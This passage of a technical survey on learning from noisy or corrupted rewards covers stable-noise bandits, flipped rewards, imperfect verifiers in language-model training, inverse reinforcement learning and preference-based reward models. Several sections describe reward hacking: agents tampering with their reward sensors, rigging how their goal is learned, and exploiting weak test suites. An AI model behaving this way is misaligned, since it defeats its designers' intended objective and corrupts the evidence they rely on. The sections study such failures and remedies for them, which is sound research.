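A robust version also counts any reward above a threshold as 0, and the threshold rises with the number of pulls. For α = 1.8, the bound on expected regret grows roughly like T^0.69 for the basic algorithm and T^0.56 for the robust one, compared with T^0.5 for Gaussian noise. For α = 1.3, the exponents are 0.81 and 0.77.

In simulations with 50 arms and 5,000 rounds, both versions had lower regret than Gaussian Thompson sampling and a robust confidence-bound method. Gaussian Thompson sampling remained competitive at α = 1.8, although with many arms it often settled on the wrong one. The tests somewhat favored the new algorithms, because they were given α and σ and the noise followed the stable distribution used in their model. Dubey and Pentland note that an inverse-gamma prior could handle an unknown scale.

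Their method also requires symmetric noise. *Thompson Sampling on Asymmetric α-Stable Bandits* (2022) extends it to skewed noise. According to *From Bandits Model to Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2023), which builds on that algorithm, the agent updates all four parameters of the distribution: exponent, skewness, scale and location.

### Flipped rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, the noise can only flip them. Suppose an action truly succeeds with probability p. The false-positive rate f is the probability that a failure earns a 1, and the false-negative rate g is the probability that a success earns a 0. The probability of observing a 1 is then

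q = f + (1 − f − g) p

If f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, then q = 0.1 + 0.7p, and an observed success rate of 0.45 means a true rate of 0.5. A Bayesian agent uses q in the likelihood of each reward and keeps a posterior over p. This posterior only allows values of p between 0 and 1, whereas solving the equation for p can give impossible values, such as −0.07 when 5% of the rewards so far are 1s.

If the flip rates are known, flipped rewards only slow learning. An error in the estimate of q makes the error in the estimate of p 1/0.7 times as large, so the agent needs about twice as many samples as it would with clean rewards.

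If the flip rates are unknown, the observed rate of 1s doesn't identify the true success rate p, however many samples there are. An observed rate of 0.45 could mean that p = 0.45 and the signal is accurate, that p = 0 and 45% of failures earn a 1, or that p = 1 and 55% of successes earn a 0.

The agent may still be able to find the best arm. If all arms share the same flip rates and f + g is below 1, a higher observed rate always means a higher true rate. If the flip rates differ between arms, a worse arm can have a higher observed rate. For example, an arm with p = 0.5 and the rates above has an observed rate of 0.45, while an arm with p = 0.4, f = 0.3 and g = 0 has an observed rate of 0.58. In a decision process, even shared rates can change the best policy. A false-positive rate of 0.1, for example, adds 0.1 to the expected reward of every step, which favours long episodes.

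#### Correcting the reward instead of the belief

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. With the flip rates 0.1 and 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The surrogate then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a true success and 0 for a true failure. For more than two reward levels, the method inverts the matrix of flip probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the optimal action values. The bound on the number of samples is multiplied by 1/(1 − f − g)², the same factor of about two as in the example.

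They estimate unknown flip rates only when each state–action pair always has the same true reward. The agent then takes the most common observed reward for a pair as the true one and counts how often the others occur. This fails if true rewards vary, because a pair that succeeds half the time looks the same as one whose reward flips half the time.

With estimated rates, the method raised the combined score on five Atari games by 84.6% at 10% noise and by 80.8% at 30% noise. But at 30% noise, *Carnival* accounted for about 70% of the gain, and the score for *Seaquest* fell from 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the flip matrix to continuous rewards by letting noise move a reward from one interval to another.

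### Language models and unreliable verifiers

Developers train language models for mathematics and programming with rewards from automatic verifiers, such as unit tests or programs that check final answers. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

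Verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. It also cites false-positive rates of 35% to 67% for language-model judges when an answer merely opens with a phrase about solving the problem step by step.

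Cai and colleagues test two corrections. The backward correction is the surrogate reward again. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate g. It multiplies the update from a rejected answer by g − 1 and the update from an accepted answer by g. With g = 0.2, the weights are −0.8 and 0.2. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the false-positive rate f is 0.1, a wrong answer has an average weight of −0.7. The model learns by making wrong answers less likely, which makes correct answers more likely because the probabilities sum to one.

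GRPO's normalisation would cancel the backward correction, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly in the update. When they artificially flipped rewards at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, training with either correction came close to matching training on clean rewards. The backward correction did worse when the assumed flip rates were too high, because it then divided by too small a number.

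In a test with a real rule-based checker, a small language model re-examined a random sample of rejected answers to estimate g. The results for one model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Training reward | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 |
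| Checker, with rejected answers re-examined | 30.1 |
| The same, with the forward correction | 33.7 |

The forward correction also had the highest average for the other three models, beating the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gain is useful but modest given how many correct answers such checkers reject.

#### When noise changes only the speed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse why training can succeed despite frequent errors. Let J = 1 − f − g, which is also the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share w of wrong answers changes at the rate

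−η × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how quickly. If J is negative, they take over. At J = 0 the model learns nothing. Experiments with artificial noise on Python tasks showed the same change of direction at zero.

False negatives are especially harmful near the end of training, when most of the answers the verifier rejects are correct. The share of wrong answers then falls as 1/t over training time t, compared with 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Cutting that share by a factor of ten takes about ten times as long with false negatives and about three times as long without them.

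One of Cai and colleagues' experiments doesn't fit this account well. They set f to 0.2 and g to either 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the answer's format, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower progress, but uncorrected training reduced the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, the score rose to 31.9%. A positive J doesn't guarantee improvement, because the simplified model describes average updates, while actual training uses small groups of answers and a limited number of steps.

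#### Errors that recur

Independent flips average out over repeated samples, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. More samples of its reward then give the agent no new evidence about the error, and Wang and colleagues' majority vote would classify the program as correct.

Zhang (2026) measured the effects of such errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Two groups of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. One group received rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false positives from the original tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. The rest included artefacts of the test suites.

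The weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the model learned. The model trained on the larger test set scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The rate of false positives didn't grow during training, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. This suggests the model hadn't learned to exploit the tests, at least at this scale and over 400 steps.

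Zhang also reports that Plesner and colleagues found training tolerates up to 15% random errors with little loss, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives in arithmetic tasks can stall or ruin training. The pattern of the errors seems to matter more than their rate.

None of these methods keeps a posterior over the true rewards. Cai and colleagues add Beta-prior pseudocounts to their estimate of g, but at 0.00001 these have practically no effect. A Bayesian version would represent uncertainty about the verifier. Suppose a designer checks 20 wrong answers, of which the verifier accepted 2, and 20 correct ones, of which it rejected 4. If unlimited further rewards are then observed at a rate of 0.45, uniform priors on f, g and p give an estimate of p of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Only checking more answers would reduce that uncertainty.

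### A constant offset

A sensor that always reads too high raises the same difficulty for numerical rewards. Add an unknown offset c to the model:

r = r̄ + c + σW

Suppose the priors are N(0, 4) for the mean reward r̄ and N(0, 1) for the offset c, and unlimited samples average 2. The samples determine only the sum r̄ + c = 2, which the agent divides in proportion to the prior variances, assigning 1.6 to the mean reward and 0.4 to the offset. The posterior variance of the mean reward is 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8, whereas an agent that ignores the offset becomes certain that the mean reward is 2. With a noise variance of 2.5, the posterior variance is 1.09 after five samples and 0.83 after 50, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the first five.

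If two arms share the offset and their samples average 2 and 3, the agent can't determine either mean, but it can infer that the second is higher by exactly 1. Thompson sampling must draw both means jointly to use this. If it draws them separately, it pulls the worse arm 19% of the time.

The situation is worse if each arm has its own sensor with its own offset. The probability that the second arm is better is then only 0.74, and further pulls don't change it. Thompson sampling continues to choose the first arm in 26% of rounds, although exploring no longer provides any information. The agent can estimate a sensor's offset from a reference action whose true mean reward it knows, provided that the sensor has the same offset for that action.

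In a decision process, even a shared offset can be harmful. In the earlier two-action example, every step has a mean reward of −1, so leaving for the goal is best. An offset of 1.5 makes the mean reward per step appear to be 0.5, and an agent that treats the observed rewards as the true ones will stay forever.

### Sensors that fail in particular states

An agent that maximises reward will seek out states where a faulty sensor reads too high. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the paper's impossibility result is that any agent can be misled if it makes no assumption about the corruption.

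Suppose, for example, that the observed reward is always 1 in state A and 0.5 in state B. Either both readings are accurate, or A's sensor is stuck and the true reward there is 0. Both possibilities produce the same data, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Whichever state the agent chooses, it gets the lower true reward in one of the two cases.

Prior knowledge about the corruption can help. Suppose one state in a hundred has a true reward of 1, and one sensor in ten is stuck at 1 regardless of the true reward. Then only about 9% of the states with a reading of 1 have a true reward of 1. If the other states have a true reward of 0.5 on average, a state with a reading of 1 has an expected true reward of about 0.55, so a state with an accurate reading of 0.8 is the better choice.

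Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to give the agent richer data that lets it learn about a state's reward without relying on the sensor in that state. If five states each report on the reward of state A and at most two of the reports are false, the majority is right. The other is to choose randomly among states with high observed rewards instead of going to the highest. If 100 states have high readings and five of these are false, a random choice lands on a false one 5% of the time, whereas the highest reading may well be false. This gives up some reward when all the sensors work, and it doesn't help if most of the high readings are false.

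### Agents that influence their own evidence

An agent may also corrupt its own reward, for example by tampering with its sensor. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the agent treat the reward as evidence about a true utility function and maximise expected utility instead of reward.

The likelihood then has to account for tampering. Suppose the agent's belief about an arm's mean reward is N(0, 4), the noise variance is 2.5, and the agent can fix the sensor at 10. Under a correct likelihood, a reading of 10 is equally probable whatever the mean, so the belief doesn't change. If the agent uses the ordinary likelihood, its posterior mean becomes 6.15. An agent that plans ahead with this faulty update would value tampering because tampering raises its estimate of the arm's mean reward.

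The agent can detect this error in advance. Under a correct update, the expected posterior mean equals the prior mean, but here the agent knows that tampering will move the mean from 0 to 6.15. Everitt and Hutter's remedy allows only actions for which the agent's predicted rewards match those implied by its beliefs about utility. This rules out tampering in the example, since the agent predicts a reading of exactly 10 while its beliefs imply a reward distributed as N(0, 6.5).

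#### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so learning it amounts to Bayesian updating about those facts. A learning process is unriggable if no choice of actions changes the expected reward function.

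In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker if the parent said "banker", and 1 for becoming a doctor if the parent said "doctor". If the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because the child can only discover what both think. If the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to say either career, the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent still decides the outcome whenever they disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can rig the process by asking the mother.

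Rigging can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child still asks her, since it expects a reward of 9 that way and only 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have given more reward under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour never involves such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable. Every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

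An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent's goal is for White or for Black to win, and the agent plays the matching side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because its goal is then to lose, which is easier than winning.

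Their counterfactual remedy is for the designer to fix a default policy and define the agent's goal as whatever it would have learned by following that policy. The agent's actual behaviour can reveal this goal but not change it. Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal.

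| What the parents will say | Standard agent's behaviour | Value it expects | Reward under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

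In the top row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and ask her before the answer counts. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding goal.

The counterfactual method requires the agent to predict what would have happened under a policy it doesn't follow, and the designer must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. The method also conflicts with the common safety measure of letting humans modify the learning process while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues point out that such a process is almost certainly riggable, so a designer who wants to correct the reward function later has to accept some risk that the agent will influence the corrections.

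## Inference from behaviour and comparisons instead of rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent that receives no rewards infers the reward function by watching someone who already knows what to aim for. The agent usually has a model of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a poker program that infers how its opponent values money and particular hands. They also recommend inferring the reward when the aim is only to imitate an expert. If the environment changes, an agent that knows the reward function can compute a new policy, but one that has only copied the expert's actions cannot.

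Behaviour rarely points to a single reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir keep a posterior over all of them. The agent starts with a prior p(R) over reward functions R. The likelihood makes better actions exponentially more probable:

p(R | choices) ∝ p(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q*(sᵢ,a)) ]

Here Q* is the optimal action value under the candidate R, and β is the rationality parameter. The demonstrator chooses at random when β is 0 and becomes nearly certain to take the best action as β grows. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as given. They also assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and isn't exploring, since otherwise the choices wouldn't be independent given R.

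### From a short walk to a posterior

Suppose a person at home can go to a café or walk to a bridge, and from the bridge can go to a park or a museum. The walk to the bridge has a reward of −1, and the day ends at the café, the park or the museum. An agent with β = 1 considers three reward functions equally likely, and it sees the person walk to the bridge and then go to the museum.

| Reward at café, park, museum | Probability of choosing the bridge | Probability of then choosing the museum | Posterior |
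|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In the last row, going to the café is worth 1 and going to the bridge is worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the person chooses the bridge with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73. The walk itself has a reward of −1 under all three candidates, so the person's choice is evidence only because Q* includes what they can do afterwards.

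The rationality parameter β plays the same role as the noise scale did for reward samples. With β = 0.2, the same two choices give posterior probabilities of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49, because either choice could easily have been a mistake. With β = 5, the agent is practically certain of the last candidate.

The denominator in the likelihood matters for the same reason as the factor 1/σ in the additive noise model. Adding 1 to the rewards at all three destinations leaves the person's choice probabilities unchanged but multiplies both numerators by e. The formula Ramachandran and Amir sample from treats the denominator as a constant, although it depends on R. Taken literally, that formula favours reward functions that assign high rewards everywhere.

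### The cost of each candidate

Every row of the table required solving a decision problem to find Q*. With reward samples, the agent could evaluate the likelihood by subtracting a proposed mean from each reward. To infer rewards from behaviour, it has to compute the optimal behaviour for each candidate reward function, and it can't list the candidates when each of 1,000 states has a continuous reward.

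Ramachandran and Amir use a sampler, PolicyWalk, that moves through a grid of reward functions and does as little planning as possible:

1. Propose a small change to the reward of one state.
2. Compute the action values of the current policy under the proposed rewards.
3. If some action now looks better than the policy's own, update the policy, starting from the old one.
4. Accept or reject the proposal according to the ratio of the two posterior densities.

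The second step takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. A small change in the rewards usually changes the optimal policy little or not at all, and the third step then takes few iterations.

With a uniform prior, they prove that the number of sampling steps grows no faster than the square of the number of states N, provided that the largest reward shrinks like 1/N. They argue that this condition does not restrict the result, since multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But with a fixed β, smaller rewards describe a demonstrator who chooses more randomly, which changes the posterior. If β rises in proportion to N to compensate, the bound grows exponentially in N.

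The agent can act on the posterior by computing the optimal policy for the posterior mean of the reward function. This policy minimises the expected loss in value, again because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. In the example, the posterior mean rewards are 1.03 for the café, 0.14 for the park and 2.77 for the museum, so the agent should go to the museum.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Although neither demonstrator's actions exactly followed the likelihood model, the inferred rewards and policies were substantially closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's earlier non-Bayesian algorithm.

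### What 80 choices out of 100 reveal

Suppose a person chooses between two actions, A and B, neither of which affects later states, and picks A 80 times out of 100. Under the exponential likelihood, the log odds of choosing A equal β times the difference between the mean rewards. The estimate of this product is ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39, with a standard error of 0.25.

The choices can determine only the product of β and the reward difference. A difference of 1.39 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 13.9 with β = 0.1. Ten thousand choices would only make the estimate of the product more precise, reducing its standard error to 0.025. If the agent knows that A is better and has independent N(0, 1) priors for ln β and the logarithm of the difference, its 95% interval for the difference is 0.29 to 4.7 even after unlimited choices. With numerical rewards, in contrast, the agent can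 estimate the noise scale from the spread of the samples.

Even the sign of the inferred reward difference depends on an assumption about how the expert plans. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of the expert's planning, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). If that model is unknown, the 80 choices of A could come from someone who usually chooses the better action or someone who usually chooses the worse one. Setting β to −1 and the reward difference to −1.39 gives the same likelihood as setting them to 1 and 1.39.

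The agent could calibrate β on a choice whose reward difference it knows. If one option's reward is higher by 1 and the person picks it 73% of the time, β is about 1. But the agent must assume the person is equally reliable when choosing between A and B, which may not be true if one decision is harder or more familiar than the other.

The inferred values also depend on the assumed shape of the decision noise. *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Chopin and Whiteley, 2012) assumes that at every decision a Gaussian error is added to the value of each action, and the person picks the action with the highest resulting value. With an error variance of 1 per action, choosing A 80% of the time implies a value difference of 1.19. The exponential model gives 1.39, but the two figures don't conflict because the scale is arbitrary. The models do disagree about relative differences.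 If the person picks the better action 99% of the time in another pair, the difference is 3.3 times as large as in the 80% pair under the exponential model, but only 2.8 times as large under the Gaussian one.

An agent can average reward samples without knowing the shape of the noise distribution, but it needs that shape to convert a person's choice frequencies into reward differences. It can test an assumed shape only by checking whether the differences it infers are consistent, so that the difference between A and C equals the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. If the person prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the exponential model predicts that they will choose A over C 94% of the time, and the Gaussian model predicts 95%. The agent would need well over a thousand choices between A and C to tell the two models apart.

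### Sampling values instead of rewards

Singh and colleagues avoid solving a decision problem for each candidate by inferring the optimal value of every state directly. The reward in their model depends only on the state. Once the state values V and the discount factor γ are given, the Bellman equation yields the rewards by subtraction:

r̄(s) = V(s) − γ maxₐ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Adding a constant to every V does not change any choice, and neither does multiplying all the values and the decision noise by the same factor. Singh and colleagues therefore choose a prior under which the values sum to zero and set the noise variance to 1, so the values are in units of decision noise. These conventions make the posterior well defined but add no information about the original scale.

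With more than two actions, the probability of a choice is an integral without a simple formula. The sampler avoids computing this integral by treating the distorted action values as further unknowns. For each observed decision, it draws a set of distorted values in which the chosen action has the highest value. Given these values, inferring V is a linear regression with Gaussian noise, like the update for shared reward weights. The sampler alternates between drawing the distorted values and inferring V.

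This alternation can be very slow, so Singh and colleagues add a step that randomly shifts and rescales all the distorted values together. In a test with seven states and 50 decisions, the posterior mean of one state's value was about −8.4, but the ordinary sampler still averaged −3.56 in the second half of a long run. The improved sampler reached the posterior mean from a much worse starting point.

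They also applied the model to the game Tetris, in which a player rotates and places falling blocks. Three features described the board: the height of the pile, the number of covered gaps and the unevenness of the surface. After seeing 100 moves by a simulated efficient player, the agent survived for 250 moves in 80 of 100 trials. Its predictions for a human player also improved as it saw more moves.

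In another experiment, a person had 10, 5, 3 or 1 seconds for each of 100 blocks and made 100, 72, 55 and 17 decisions in time, respectively. The posterior was wider with fewer decisions. It also shifted noticeably between the 10-second and 5-second conditions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the missing decisions. Hurried choices may also have contributed to the shift, because the model fixes the noise variance at 1 and so would represent a player who makes more mistakes as one who cares less about every feature.

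### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Behaviour can leave more than the scale of the rewards undetermined. In the earlier problem with one ordinary state and a goal, the demonstrator can leave for the goal or stay. If leaving is the better action, its value is r̄(leave), and the value of staying is r̄(stay) + r̄(leave). The log odds of leaving are then −β r̄(stay). The reward for leaving cancels because the demonstrator eventually has to leave exactly once. If the demonstrator leaves 73% of the time, we can infer that β r̄(stay) = −1, but we can't infer anything about the reward for leaving.

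This is a case of potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero at the goal, and change the rewards to

r̄′(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. Every Q*(s,a) falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in s, so the differences between their values do not change.

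Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that there is nothing else to find from one such demonstrator. Their demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for choosing randomly, which also leads to exponential choice probabilities. If the agent knows the choice probabilities π exactly, the possible reward functions are

r̄(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

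for any function v. Each choice of v gives one reward function, and v is then the demonstrator's value function. With ten states and four actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities supply 30 independent numbers, since those in each state sum to one, and the other ten remain free.

If v is the same in every state, the formula adds a constant to every reward. This does not change behaviour in a task that never ends, but it can in a task with a goal, because it rewards or penalises longer episodes. In the example with one ordinary state, adding c to both rewards changes the log odds of leaving by −βc.

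Skalse and colleagues prove that the original exponential likelihood leaves the same ambiguity in rewards that depend on the state and action, if β is known. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is ambiguous too. Demonstrators who never make mistakes reveal much less, because the agent learns which actions are best in each state but not by how much. Noise in the choices therefore helps the agent infer the reward, provided that the agent knows the form of the noise.

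#### When the ambiguity matters

Whether the ambiguity is a problem depends on what the agent will do with the inferred rewards. Shaping never changes the optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrator acted, so an agent that only needs a policy for that environment can use any shaped version of the rewards.

Shaped rewards can lead to wrong choices when the environment changes. In the café example, setting Φ(bridge) = 5 raises the reward for walking to the bridge from −1 to 4 and lowers the museum's reward from 3 to −2, which leaves the person's choices unchanged. But if the park and the museum close and the day ends at the bridge, an agent with the shaped rewards will prefer the bridge, at 4, to the café, at 1, even though the true reward for going to the bridge is still −1.

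#### Two demonstrators with different patience

A second demonstrator can resolve much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same rewards but different discount factors or environments identifies those rewards up to a constant, if the two problems differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and separately treats the case where only the discount factor varies.

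Suppose each person can take a reward now or wait one step for a later reward y. With β = 1, the log odds of taking the reward now are D − γy, where D is the reward for taking it minus any immediate reward for waiting. One person's choices determine only this difference, not D and γy separately. If a person with γ = 0.5 takes the reward now half the time and one with γ = 0.9 does so 31% of the time, the log odds are 0 and −0.8, so y must be 2 and D must be 1.

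The accuracy depends on how much the two people's discount factors differ. With 100 choices from each person, the standard error of y is about 0.7. If the discount factors were 0.85 and 0.9 instead, the standard error would be about 6, and the estimate would be useless. The agent also has to know both discount factors and assume that the two people want the same things.

### Comparing whole trajectories

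Instead of demonstrating a task, a person can compare two attempts at it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and its return is the total reward along it. The usual likelihood is again exponential:

probability of preferring trajectory 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (return 1 − return 2)))

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations because the person may judge pieces of behaviour that no sensible demonstrator would produce. Skalse and colleagues find that an agent can identify the reward of every possible transition if it has unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length and knows β. One of these comparisons, between a single step and doing nothing, fixes the level of the reward. If the person compares only complete trajectories, some reward shaping remains undetectable.

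These results rely on the person making mistakes in the assumed way. Suppose someone prefers gold to silver 73% of the time and silver to bronze 95% of the time. With β = 1, gold is worth 1 more than silver and silver 3 more than bronze, so getting silver for certain is better than an even chance of gold or bronze. If the person never made a mistake, the agent would learn only the order of the three and couldn't tell whether the gamble was better than silver. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons are therefore not enough to find the best policy in environments with random transitions.

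#### Dueling posterior sampling

A comparison gives one label for two whole trajectories, so the agent has to work out which steps were responsible. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a regression in which the unknowns are the mean rewards of all state–action pairs. For each comparison, the feature vector x contains the differences in how often the two trajectories visited each pair, and the label y is ½ if the person prefers the second trajectory and −½ otherwise. The analysis assumes that the probability of preferring the second trajectory is ½ plus the difference in returns, with returns scaled to keep this probability between 0 and 1.

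After each comparison, the agent updates a Gaussian distribution over the rewards, with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹:

M = λI + Σ xxᵀ

mean = M⁻¹ Σ yx

Suppose the person prefers the second trajectory, which makes two more visits to plots with water than the first and one fewer to plots with shade. With λ = 1, the estimated rewards are 0.17 for water and −0.08 for shade. The algorithm assigns credit in proportion to the differences in visits, and later comparisons with other differences correct the estimates. The distribution isn't an exact posterior, because the labels are binary and the method widens the covariance to obtain its guarantee.

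In each round, the agent draws two sets of rewards and transition probabilities, computes the best policy for each, follows both and asks for a comparison. Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected regret over T steps eventually grows no faster than

(number of states) × √(2 × number of actions × T × ln(number of actions))

The regret includes that of both policies. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no bound for a finite run, and it requires the linear preference model.

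The experiments tested the algorithm on RiverSwim, on random processes with ten states and five actions, and on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. A simulated person compared the hidden returns. Over 100 runs per setting, the algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with posterior sampling that received every numerical reward.

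On RiverSwim, most versions did better with moderately noisy preferences than with nearly error-free ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that error-free preferences make it harder to escape the small downstream reward. They simulated the person's errors with a logistic or linear model, so these tests don't show how well the method works with real people, whose errors may depend on what they are comparing.

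### Paying for answers

In Dueling Posterior Sampling, the agent receives a comparison after every pair of trajectories without penalty. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study an agent that must decide when asking a question is worth the penalty.

The problem is a bandit with N arms. Pulling arm a produces an outcome of 1 with unknown probability φₐ and 0 otherwise. A person has an unknown preference θₐ between 0 and 1 for each arm. The reward is θₐ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θₐ if it is 0, but the agent sees only the outcome. It can ask the person about an arm, for a penalty of 1, and gets a yes with probability θₐ. The priors on all φₐ and θₐ are uniform.

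Thompson sampling fails here because it only takes actions that might be the best one. Asking a question has a reward of −1, while every arm's mean reward is at least 0, so the agent never asks. Its belief about every θₐ stays uniform, so every arm has an expected reward of ½ however well the agent knows the outcomes. Jeon and Van Roy state that the agent then picks arms uniformly at random. This isn't quite right with three or more arms, since arms with more extreme outcome probabilities are more likely to be the best, but regret still grows in proportion to time.

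Information-directed sampling, a method that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, chooses the probabilities of the actions so as to minimise

(expected regret in this round)² / (information gained in this round)

Suppose the best arm has an expected reward of 0.7, the agent's favourite arm has 0.6, and the agent has pulled that arm about a thousand times. Another pull has an expected regret of 0.1 and yields at most about 0.0005 units of information. A first question about an untested preference has an expected regret of 1.7 and yields 0.19 units. The ratio of squared expected regret to information is 20 for always pulling and 15 for always asking, but only about 3 for asking with a probability of 6%. If the favourite arm were only 0.01 worse than the best one, the agent would have less to gain from the answers and would ask with a probability of only 0.1%.

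Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than T to the power ¾, up to logarithmic factors. But with 16 arms, their bound falls below one unit of regret per round only after more than 20 billion rounds. Their simulations are more informative: averaged over ten problems with 16 arms, regret grew roughly like the square root of T. Agents that tried every arm and question 100 or 500 times before settling on one arm still missed the best arm in a significant number of cases.

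### Reward models for language models

Jeon and Van Roy point out that developers of language models also gather human feedback first and then use it without further exploration. The developers typically show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a neural network, the reward model, to score each answer, using the exponential comparison likelihood with β set to 1. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces answers with high scores.

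This procedure normally yields a single reward model. A Bayesian version keeps a distribution over reward models, for example over the weights θ of the network's last layer. The score is then a weighted sum of features, as in the linear reward model. If δ is the difference between the features of two answers and p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first, a Gaussian approximation to the posterior has precision

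V⁻¹ = V₀⁻¹ + Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ

Each comparison adds at most ¼δδᵀ, which is as much as the agent would learn from one numerical sample of the reward difference with a noise scale of 2. A comparison with an obvious winner adds much less.

It is tempting to treat the score as a reward sample, r = r̄ + σW, and to apply the methods for noisy rewards. But the score doesn't fit that model:

- Scoring the same answer again returns the same number, error included, so averaging repeated scores removes nothing.
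- Comparisons within a prompt don't fix the level of the scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score for one prompt changes no predicted preference.
- The unit depends on how consistently people choose, because the data identify only β times the difference in reward.
- Similar answers share features and therefore errors.

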